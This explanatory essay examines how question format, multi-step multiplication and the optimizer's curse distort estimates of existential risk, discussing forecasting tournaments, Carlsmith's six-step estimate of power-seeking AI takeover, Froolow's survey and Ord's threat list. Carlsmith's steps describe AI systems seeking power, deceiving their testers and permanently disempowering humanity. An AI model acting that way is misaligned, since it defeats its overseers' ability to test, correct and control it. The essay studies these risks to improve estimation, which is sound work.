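People may also anchor on an even spread over the available options. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found in five studies that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split among the categories a question lists. Dividing the same possibilities into different categories therefore changes the answers, an effect known as partition dependence. It occurred with both separate events and numerical ranges. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

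This starting point is a uniform prior over the categories. With two options, extinction or survival, each starts at 50%. If a form instead lists survival and four kinds of extinction (through AI, nuclear war, an engineered disease and natural causes), each option starts at 20%, and extinction as a whole starts at 80%. Few people would leave their answers there, but if they adjusted too little, the longer list would produce a higher total for extinction.

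The following calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how little of this bias is needed to produce an answer like the graduates'. Suppose a person's considered belief is that an event has a 1 in a million chance of happening, and the answer moves a tenth of the way from that belief towards an even split between "yes" and "no". In percentages, the result is:

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

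If the person thinks in factors of ten instead, odds of 1 to a million are six factors of ten from even odds. Moving a tenth of the way there leaves 5.4 factors of ten, or about 1 in 250,000.

| Considered belief | A tenth of the way to 50%, in percentages | A tenth of the way to even odds, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in a million | 5.0% | 1 in 250,000 |
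| 1 in a billion | 5.0% | 1 in 130 million |

On the percentage scale, the three people give almost the same answer, although their beliefs differ by a factor of up to a million. The bias inflates the first person's estimate about 50-fold and the last person's about 50 million-fold. On the scale of factors of ten, the same bias inflates the estimates only 2- to 8-fold.

Titotal's imaginary friend Ed did something similar with his 5% for Yellowstone. Moving from 50% to 5% may have felt to him like a large concession to common sense. In odds, he had moved only from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, still far from the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000.

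People also differ in what they mean by a low number. Karger recalled a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and gave a figure of about 15%. A listener who took this figure literally would think she was more worried than the median expert in the tournament, whose estimate was a fifth of hers.

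### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers?

Nobody had tested the two ways of asking on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave his interview in 2024. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Fox and Clemen's results partly support this, because partition dependence weakened as people knew more about the subject. But they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others estimate probabilities.

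Another commenter replied that the effect on superforecasters could be smaller but still very large. If asking for odds lowered the public's estimates by a factor of a million, the effect on superforecasters could be a thousand times smaller and still lower their estimates by a factor of a thousand. That would turn 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000.

Experts can also hold a stable view because they have anchored on someone else's estimate. Karger saw experts in the tournament base their forecasts on the work of Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. Superforecasters objected that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. titotal describes how a prominent thinker may offer a rough figure such as 5%, others may hesitate to stray far from it, and newcomers may then see many clever people in agreement. If the first figure had been 0.1%, the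 consensus might have formed around that instead. Experts who anchored this way would give consistent answers whether asked for percentages or odds, but their consistency would be little evidence that the original guess was accurate.

A follow-up to the tournament gives better evidence that the question format doesn't fully explain why careful people disagree. The institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. They spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well. The worried group still put the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Both groups answered the same questions, so the wording cannot explain why one figure was 250 times the other, though it could have raised or lowered both.

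The tournament's definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 survivors, may also have raised its estimates. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Grilo suggested that many forecasters were imagining the loss of 99 to 99.99% of the population. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the threshold. Forecasters who pictured such a disaster would have given the probability of a more likely event than the one in the question.

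### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

The results so far give some reason to distrust the superforecasters' lower estimates. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the worst surprises were about AI. The next table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcomes.

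| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on AI progress, and odds of about 3 to 1 are reasonable. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent, and they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

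If the same weights applied to extinction, an average of the two groups' estimates would rise from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even weighting the experts 65 to 1 would raise it only to 3%, the experts' own figure. Someone who had relied entirely on the superforecasters would have to raise their estimate eightfold to reach 3%. These changes are large for policy, but small compared with the wording's effect on the graduates.

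The weights probably don't carry over to forecasts of extinction, because predicting test scores accurately does not make someone accurate about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall, as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Experts tended to expect faster progress in climate technology too, which made them less accurate there. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

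The forecasts of AI progress are more relevant to people whose low estimates depend on timing. In the project with 22 participants, both groups put the chance of AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were also close, with the worried group giving a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the sceptics giving 30%. Many of the sceptics seem to have expected the danger to come later, so faster progress is a reason for them to raise their estimate for this century. But they did not expect to raise it much. Even the most informative short-term question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

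The superforecasters' record is a reason to doubt 0.38%, but it doesn't support the graduates' figure of 1 in 30 million. When the institute tested educated members of the public on the resolved questions, they did far worse than the tournament's participants, with a typical score equivalent to about the 3rd percentile. This poor record is a reason to doubt both of the graduates' answers.

### Asking about one in a million

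Morris describes two opposite errors people make with very small probabilities. They usually ignore such probabilities, but when asked to consider an unlikely event, they tend to give it too much weight. Asking people for an estimate may therefore raise the number they give.

Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Used as an estimate, the larger figure would inflate a correct figure of 0.000001% by a factor of 1,000. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, argued that forecasters' errors probably lean toward overestimates. People rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so he expected them to say 0.001% when they meant something much smaller more often than the reverse. He suggested first asking which factor-of-ten range the chance falls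 in, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then asking for an exact figure.

Morris proposes comparisons with known risks, which Karger tried with Rodriguez during their interview. He asked her for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the figure of about 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered.

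Researchers can check an answer about stings against death records, but they have no way to do this for extinction through AI. Karger hopes to narrow the gap with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. In 2024 he described early results from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate low-probability forecasts than others, but he did not yet know whether the results would hold up. The institute's review of the 38 questions still listed methods for improving such forecasts as forthcoming work.

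## Step-by-step estimates of AI takeover

If one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 25% and another at 0.1%, a reader can't tell from the two figures where the two people disagree. Some analysts therefore divide the path to disaster into steps, estimate a probability for each, and multiply. Each step is easier to argue about than the total, but small errors at every step can produce a large error in the final estimate.

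### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. To estimate how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070, he gave a credence (his degree of confidence, expressed as a probability) for each of six steps, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened. The last two columns show how his figures change if the odds at every step are doubled or halved.

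| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Odds doubled | Odds halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that has advanced skills, makes plans and understands what power would allow it to do | 65% | 79% | 48% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 89% | 67% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 57% | 25% |
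| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 79% | 48% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 57% | 25% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| All six | 5.1% | 18% | 0.9% |

Steps 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On step 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to give systems fully safe goals, because developers select systems for how they behave without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But a system only has to behave safely in the situations it encounters. He also thought tests would expose many dangerous systems unless the systems deceived their testers, and that regulation and liability would make developers reluctant to deploy systems that might be unsafe.

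On step 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than humanity permanently losing control. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. But if AI had done that much damage, people would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

These credences record one person's views in April 2021. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. Raising step 1 to 100% would have increased the original product only to 7.9%, so he had probably raised his estimates for some of the later steps too.

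Other estimates are both higher and lower than Carlsmith's. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the six steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they put the chance of all six at 1%. They gave only 25% for step 4, 5% for step 5 and 40% for step 6. Carlsmith moved a little towards their view.

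### Modest caution, six times over

Doubling the odds turns 65 to 35 into 130 to 35, or 79%. A cautious analyst could easily defend any figure in the table's third column, and none looks alarmist beside the original. Together they multiply the result by 3.4, so if Carlsmith's credences are the best estimates, the cautious total of 18% is inflated by that factor.

Errors in the other direction have a larger effect, because the probability of a likely step can fall much further than it can rise. Halving the odds at every step divides the total by 5.9. Since a probability cannot exceed 100%, caution could inflate a best estimate of 5.1% by a factor of at most 19.6, whereas Superfund's multiplied upper bounds had no such ceiling in practice. The takeover estimate could, however, be too low by any factor.

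Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps and got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

He also wrote a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He chose these numbers to be consistent with the longer version, so the agreement is not independent support. But with fewer steps, the same caution at each step changes the final estimate less. Doubling the odds at each step gives 14%, and halving them gives 1.1%.

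### Froolow's distributions

In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Froolow argued that single figures leave out an important feature of such models. He surveyed 42 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and of two forums where people regularly discuss AI risk, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He asked questions similar to Carlsmith's, but assumed that AGI would arrive, set no deadline, and separated loss of control from deliberate misuse.

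He then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to estimate how many alien civilisations there are:

1. For each of the six questions, the computer picks one respondent's answer at random.
2. It multiplies the six answers to get one possible risk.
3. It repeats this 5,000 times.

About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% of them were 50% or higher. Low results are common because one unlikely step makes the total low, and later steps cannot raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the total at 1.3%.

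For his headline, Froolow used the geometric mean of odds. This means converting all *n* results to odds, multiplying them together, taking the *n*th root, and converting the answer back to a probability. It came to 1.6%. The survey supports several other figures, which he gave in the essay or in reply to comments:

| How the survey answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each question by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
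| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then take the mean | 9.6% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then take the median | About 3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The top figure is almost 12 times the bottom one, although both use the same answers and the geometric mean of odds. The top figure averages the answers to each question before multiplying, while the bottom one averages the results after multiplying. Many answers to individual questions were high, and confident "yes" answers pulled those averages up. After multiplication, most results were low, and the very lowest pulled the average down.

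A few respondents therefore had a large influence on the headline estimate. When a commenter suggested dropping the most extreme answers, Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% for each question, which raised the estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. He had also changed answers of 0% to 1% before starting. Otherwise, a single 0% could have made the geometric mean zero.

Froolow described 1.6% as the best guess of people interested in AI risk. Yet all 44 respondents to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk gave higher figures, the lowest being 1.9%. People who choose that work are probably more worried than most, but they belong to the community whose view Froolow wanted to summarise.

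### Why the median is not enough

A simpler example shows how the averages differ. Suppose there are six independent steps, and the probability of each has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Each step has a mean probability of 50%, so the mean chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, which matches Froolow's headline figure only by coincidence. The median is only about 0.34%.

In 64,000 worlds drawn from this prior, disaster would strike about 1,000. Half the worlds would have a risk below 0.34%, but only about 30 of the disasters would happen in them. A person who did not know which world was hers would face a 1 in 64 chance of disaster, so the median would understate her risk by a factor of 4.5.

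Froolow's critics mainly replied that a choice under uncertainty should be based on the mean probability. One of them described a bet on two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal chances of each. The player wins $80 if both land heads and otherwise loses $20. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%. A player who relied on it would expect to lose about $11, and so would turn down a good bet.

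Froolow answered that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for pooling forecasts, though he did not insist on it and cared more about the distribution. A commenter quoted Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean for combining experts' overall views, partly because it beat the arithmetic mean in the two large tests that he knew of. But Sevilla recommends the arithmetic mean for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. Froolow presented his results as the risks in different worlds we might live in, only one of which can be ours.

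The comparison with alien civilisations is also misleading. If a coin toss decides whether there are 10 billion civilisations or none, the mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone. The mean is therefore a poor guide to whether any exist. In Froolow's model, however, the uncertain quantity is the probability of the disaster, so its mean is the chance that the disaster happens.

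A low median therefore doesn't show that the mean is inflated, and replacing single figures with distributions doesn't by itself lower the mean. As with the Superfund inputs, the means of independent steps multiply, so Carlsmith's total would still be 5.1% if each of his credences were the mean of a wide range.

Froolow was right that the spread matters for deciding what to investigate. He compared AI risk to a house that may have faulty wiring. If an electrician named Smith did the work, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. An owner who thinks there is an 18% chance that it was Smith faces a risk of about 10%, which is an expected loss of about $50,000 a year on a $500,000 house. It is therefore worth paying $30,000 for new wiring that cuts the risk to 1%, although the median risk of 1% would have suggested doing nothing. But it would be better to find out who did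 the work first. That information is worth up to about $25,000, because there is an 82% chance that the owner can keep the $30,000.

### When the steps share a cause

The mean changes if the uncertainties are related. In the example with six uniform priors, suppose all six steps have the same unknown probability *p*. The mean is then the average of *p*⁶ between 0 and 1, which is 1/7, or 14%. That is about nine times the figure for independent steps, although each step still has a mean of 50%.

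Mixing answers from different people removes such relationships. Another of Froolow's critics imagined an optimist who gives every step 10% and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, so someone who trusted them equally would estimate 47%. But if a computer randomly picks one of their two answers for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, because almost every combination includes at least one of the optimist's answers, and each of those cuts the total by about 90%.

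The survey had a milder version of this problem. Keeping each person's answers together gave a mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when Froolow mixed answers from different people. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but he accepted that ignoring correlation might be cutting his result by about half. He argued that this was tolerable when the answers differed by factors of ten or more.

The superforecasters' estimates for the steps do not multiply to their overall estimate either. Their answers for steps 4, 5 and 6 multiply to 0.5%, so the total could not exceed that even if the first three steps were certain, but their overall estimate was 1%. A group's estimates need not multiply, since a forecaster who thinks one step likely may think the others likely too. On separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe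 from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though the later deadline may explain why this is higher than 1%.

### Donald Trump's six stages

People who think step-by-step estimates run low often cite Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump was leading the polls at the time. Silver divided the race into six stages, including the first state contests, the period when other candidates drop out, and the final effort to win over the party establishment. As titotal recounts, he assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each one. Multiplying the six chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, which is also the mean for six steps of unknown probability.

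Silver was pessimistic about Trump's chances because, according to the extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he thought that parties want reliable and electable nominees, and that Trump did worse on both counts than almost anyone. He therefore expected the party to go to great lengths to stop him. Trump won the nomination in 2016, and Silver acknowledged his error in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*.

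Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his account, which Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the most important cause is failing to imagine how much one would have learned by a later stage. Silver probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been winning for months.

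A small calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a forecaster who is 90% sure that party leaders can stop Trump, in which case he has a 45% chance at each stage. If they can't, he has a 95% chance at each. His chance at the first stage is:

0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.50

His chance of surviving all six is not 1.6%, however, but:

0.9 × 0.45⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.081

Each victory is evidence that the leaders cannot stop him. A forecaster who took this into account would give him an 86% chance by the sixth stage. Using 50% at every stage makes the result five times too low.

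The formula is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, as Carlsmith's are. But it is difficult to condition on those steps in the abstract. An analyst who reaches step 5 has to imagine a world that has deployed dangerous AI, knowingly or not, and suffered $1 trillion of damage. That world may have weaker institutions or more capable AI than the one the analyst had in mind at step 1.

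Reluctance to sound overconfident also lowers the overall probability. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* suggests that this meant roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Those figures might have sounded reckless without the markets. Yudkowsky warns that people who avoid such high probabilities can make anything look nearly impossible by adding stages. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but someone who won't go above 80% for any step gets at most 26%.

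There may also be other routes to the same outcome. Yudkowsky gives this as a second cause in the passage Kaufman quotes, though he doubts it mattered much in Silver's forecast. It does affect Carlsmith's estimate, which Carlsmith calls a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or AI that lacks some of the properties in step 1 might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also leaves out disasters that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to dominate others.

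### How much the Trump forecast proves

One failed forecast is weak evidence about a method. Something with a 2% chance should happen once in 50 times, and people remember this case because the unlikely outcome happened. Titotal notes that a long campaign does make an outsider's victory less likely. Anyone who had ignored the stages would have overestimated the chances of earlier candidates who led only briefly, such as Herman Cain.

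The multiplication may not have been the main problem. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* blames analysts' commitment to the theory that parties decide nominations, which made it hard for them to accept the polls. A forecaster with that prior could have reached a low estimate without multiplying stages. In a later post, *Did data journalism lose*, the Consortium argues that Trump became a recognisably serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. On that view, Silver's failure to revise his forecast was a worse mistake than the original 2%.

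Estimating the risk without breaking it into steps can also lead to errors. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that people who make a single overall estimate can overlook how many things have to happen. Someone who finds AI takeover plausible as a story may forget to ask whether anyone would deploy the system or whether people could stop it.

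A long list of steps also doesn't show that an event is very unlikely unless there is an argument that the steps are independent. AGB, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that humanity has about a 0.001% chance of lasting a billion years, because it would have to survive 16 or 17 successive periods, each twice as long as the last, with an even chance each time. Another user replied that one can also describe extinction next year as a long conjunction, in which Alice dies, Bob dies, and so on through billions of people. Multiplying their individual chances of death would give far too low a probability, because a single disaster could kill them all. Similarly, a common cause could enable humanity to survive every period.

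### Steps to disaster, steps to safety

The direction of the error depends partly on whether the list contains steps to disaster or conditions for safety. Someone who knows nothing about six steps to disaster, and gives each 50%, gets a 1.6% chance of disaster. If the same person instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to stay safe, and gives each 50%, the chance of disaster is 98.4%. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers think the second kind of list is more natural for AI. One of Froolow's critics agreed that such a model would give much higher risks, but thought they would probably be overestimates.

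When the probabilities of the steps to a disaster are multiplied together, estimates that drift towards 50% can make the total too low or too high. They make it too low when every step is likely, as in the example with 95%. But if one step has a true probability of 1% and a cautious analyst says 10%, that error alone makes the total ten times too high.

Whether Carlsmith's 5.1% was too low or too high therefore depends on the probabilities he gave the steps, above all step 5. His allowance for other routes adds only one or two percentage points. Changing only step 5, from his 40% to the superforecasters' 5%, reduces the total to 0.6%, a larger change than halving the odds at all six steps. Froolow's respondents disagreed about the same issue. The 14 self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about 3 in 4, while the others put it at about 1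 in 2. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' totals.

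## Ranking threats by estimated probability

Carlsmith studied a single threat, but a foundation or government that wants to prevent catastrophes has to compare many. One way to compare them is to estimate the probability of each and rank them from highest to lowest. The estimate at the top of such a list tends to be too high, even when nobody has erred on the side of caution and the errors in the estimates average out to zero.

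### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts rank projects by estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average because it has the highest error.

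The effect is weaker when the projects truly differ in value, because errors are then less likely to decide which one ranks first. In *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected overestimate at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The effect grows with the number of projects, and among 100 equally good ones, the top estimate is on average 2.5 standard deviations too high.

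Choosing the top project may still be the right decision, but *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) explains that it is a mistake to expect the project to be as good as it looks. Gelman sees a similar mathematical structure in the "winner's curse" at auctions. For example, a contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

Analysts can undo deliberate caution by going back to the values they actually believe, but this doesn't correct the optimizer's curse. The curse also affects analysts who never meant to be cautious, and they can't tell from the list which estimates are too high.

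### Ord's list of threats

The best-known ranking of threats to humanity is in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He gives these chances of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
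| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics, supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million |
| Exploding stars | 1 in a billion |

The least understood threats rank highest. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but we would also see it if new technologies really were the greatest danger.

In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord derived his figure for AI from a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. He rated engineered pandemics far above natural ones because their makers might be trying to kill as many people as possible. In the book, he says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

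### One hundred threats with random errors

Titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, argues that the errors in such lists are much larger than a factor of three. His simulation works as follows:

1. The computer draws a true risk for each of 100 threats from a power law with an exponent of 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million. Only a tenth of threats have a risk above 1 in a million, and only a hundredth have one above 1 in 100,000.
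2. It multiplies each true risk by a random error to get an estimate. The errors are lognormal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the true risk.
4. It repeats the process several thousand times.

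In one run, the top threat had an estimated risk of 6.64% and a true risk of 0.00002%. Typically, the estimate was about 1% and the true risk was about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000.

A short calculation gives nearly the same factor. The largest of 100 such errors has a median of 4.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 84,000. Most of the true risks are within a factor of ten of each other, so the threat with the largest error usually ranks first. Sometimes a more dangerous threat with a smaller error ranks above it, which brings the figure down to 60,000.

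These errors are unbiased only in the sense that half of the estimates are too low and half too high. As with the Surry reactor, a few very high values pull the mean far above the median. For a threat at the floor, the average estimate is nearly 8,000 times the true risk even before the threats are ranked. The estimates for Smith and Winkler's projects had no such bias.

Titotal varied the inputs one at a time:

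- With 10 threats the overestimate was about 1,000-fold, and with 1,000 threats about a million-fold.
- Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplied the overestimate by about 100.
- Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 made little difference, while lowering it to 1.5 reduced the overestimate noticeably.
- Even when evaluators underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still too high by about an order of magnitude.

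Combining several favourable settings could remove the overestimate, while combining unfavourable ones raised it to a trillion-fold. The model also leaves out correlation between threats, and he expects that including it would weaken the curse.

### Speculative threats and added caution

In another run, titotal gave half of the threats errors with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the other half errors with a standard deviation of two orders. He called the first group "grounded" and the second "speculative", and drew the true risks in both from the same power law. The top speculative threat typically appeared 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

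Caution widens this gap if analysts inflate their estimates more for threats they know less about. Suppose they report a value one standard deviation above their estimate for every threat. That multiplies the grounded estimates by 10 and the speculative ones by 100, so the top speculative threat would appear about 1,750 times as dangerous as the top grounded one. A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. Titotal did not model this unequal bias.

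### Shrinking the top estimate

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the prior, and further the noisier the estimate is. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind and call them "disciplined skepticism". The charity evaluator GiveWell similarly divided its estimate for deworming programmes by about eight, because the evidence relied heavily on a single trial. Titotal looked for comparable corrections in estimates of existential risk and found none.

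His own assumptions determine how large the correction should be. Let *t* be the number of orders of magnitude by which the true risk exceeds the floor, *e* the same for the estimate, and *σ* the standard deviation of the error:

1. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, the prior weight of *t* is proportional to 10⁻ᵗ, which equals exp(−2.303*t*).
2. If the true value is *t*, the chance of getting the estimate *e* is proportional to exp(−(*e* − *t*)² / 2*σ*²).
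3. Multiplying the two and completing the square gives a weight proportional to exp(−(*t* − (*e* − 2.303*σ*²))² / 2*σ*²).

The result is a bell curve with the same spread as the error, centred 2.303*σ*² orders of magnitude below the estimate. With *σ* = 2, the shift is 9.2 orders of magnitude.

An estimate of 1% is five orders of magnitude above the floor, so the curve is centred 4.2 orders below the floor, at about 1 in 160 billion. The prior rules out values below the floor, leaving only the upper tail of the curve, most of which lies just above the floor. The corrected median is 1 in 2.9 million, only 3.4 times the floor. Under these assumptions, the evaluator's estimate hardly affects the corrected median, which would be 1 in 1.65 million even for an estimate of almost 100%.

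However, the correction to a fixed estimate depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 1 in 100,000, an estimate of 1% gets a corrected median of 1 in 40,000. Titotal calls his floor arbitrary and says he chose it to make the top simulated estimates resemble those on real lists. He adds that it doesn't affect the size of the overestimate, which is true in his simulation because moving the floor moves the estimates too.

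The best estimate is the mean, about 1 in 85,000. It is much higher than the median because there is a roughly 1 in 900 chance that the true risk exceeds 0.1%, and those cases account for nearly two thirds of the mean. An estimate of 1% is inflated about 850-fold relative to the mean and 29,000-fold relative to the median.

The next table shows the same 1% estimate corrected under other assumptions. Each prior starts at 1 in 10 million, and the second column gives one standard deviation of the error.

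| Prior for the true risk | Error | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 2 | Factor of 100 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 85,000 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | Factor of 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | Factor of 3 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 180 |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | Factor of 100 | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 600 |
| Log-uniform up to 100% | Factor of 100 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 13 |

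The best estimate depends mostly on the assumed prior. Replacing the power law with a log-uniform prior, while keeping the same large errors, raises the estimate more than 6,000-fold. The result is higher than the original 1%, because the evaluator may have underestimated the risk, and the possibility of a true risk of 10% or 50% adds a lot to the mean. The estimate also depends on the size of the errors. If Ord's estimates are accurate to within about a factor of three, even the steep power law only roughly halves an estimate of 1%.

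The formula does not include the number of threats. A longer list makes a very high estimate more likely to turn up, but a given estimate needs the same correction whether the evaluator looked at one threat or 1,000. Titotal accepts that the curse would not apply to a threat picked at random, but under his prior a high estimate for that threat would need just as much shrinkage. The correction therefore applies in full even though Ord listed only about a dozen causes.

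### Where could the prior come from?

Titotal chose a power law because the sizes of many hazards, including earthquakes, wildfires and wars, roughly follow one, often with an exponent between 2 and 3. He concedes that this is weak support. Those laws describe small and large events of one kind, whereas he needs a distribution of extinction probabilities across different kinds of threat. He expects that if his argument is wrong, the power law will be the reason.

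His choice implies that, before anyone makes an estimate, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true risk above 1% is about 1 in 1,000. A commenter on the post, Jack_S, objected that the model assumes high-probability threats are practically absent. Another, Jim Buhler, compared the problem with global health, where people know how effective most programmes are, so they can sensibly distrust a claim that a new one is far better. He doubted that anyone has a comparable prior for existential threats.

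Jack_S also argued that threats do not get onto the list at random. Several people independently identified AI as a danger, often long before anyone estimated its probability, and researchers with no ties to the original community later came to share the concern. Titotal thinks the people who rank threats influenced each other so much that their agreement is weak evidence. He points out that Yudkowsky, who influenced many of them, considered nanotechnology war the top threat in 1999 and expected it by 2015.

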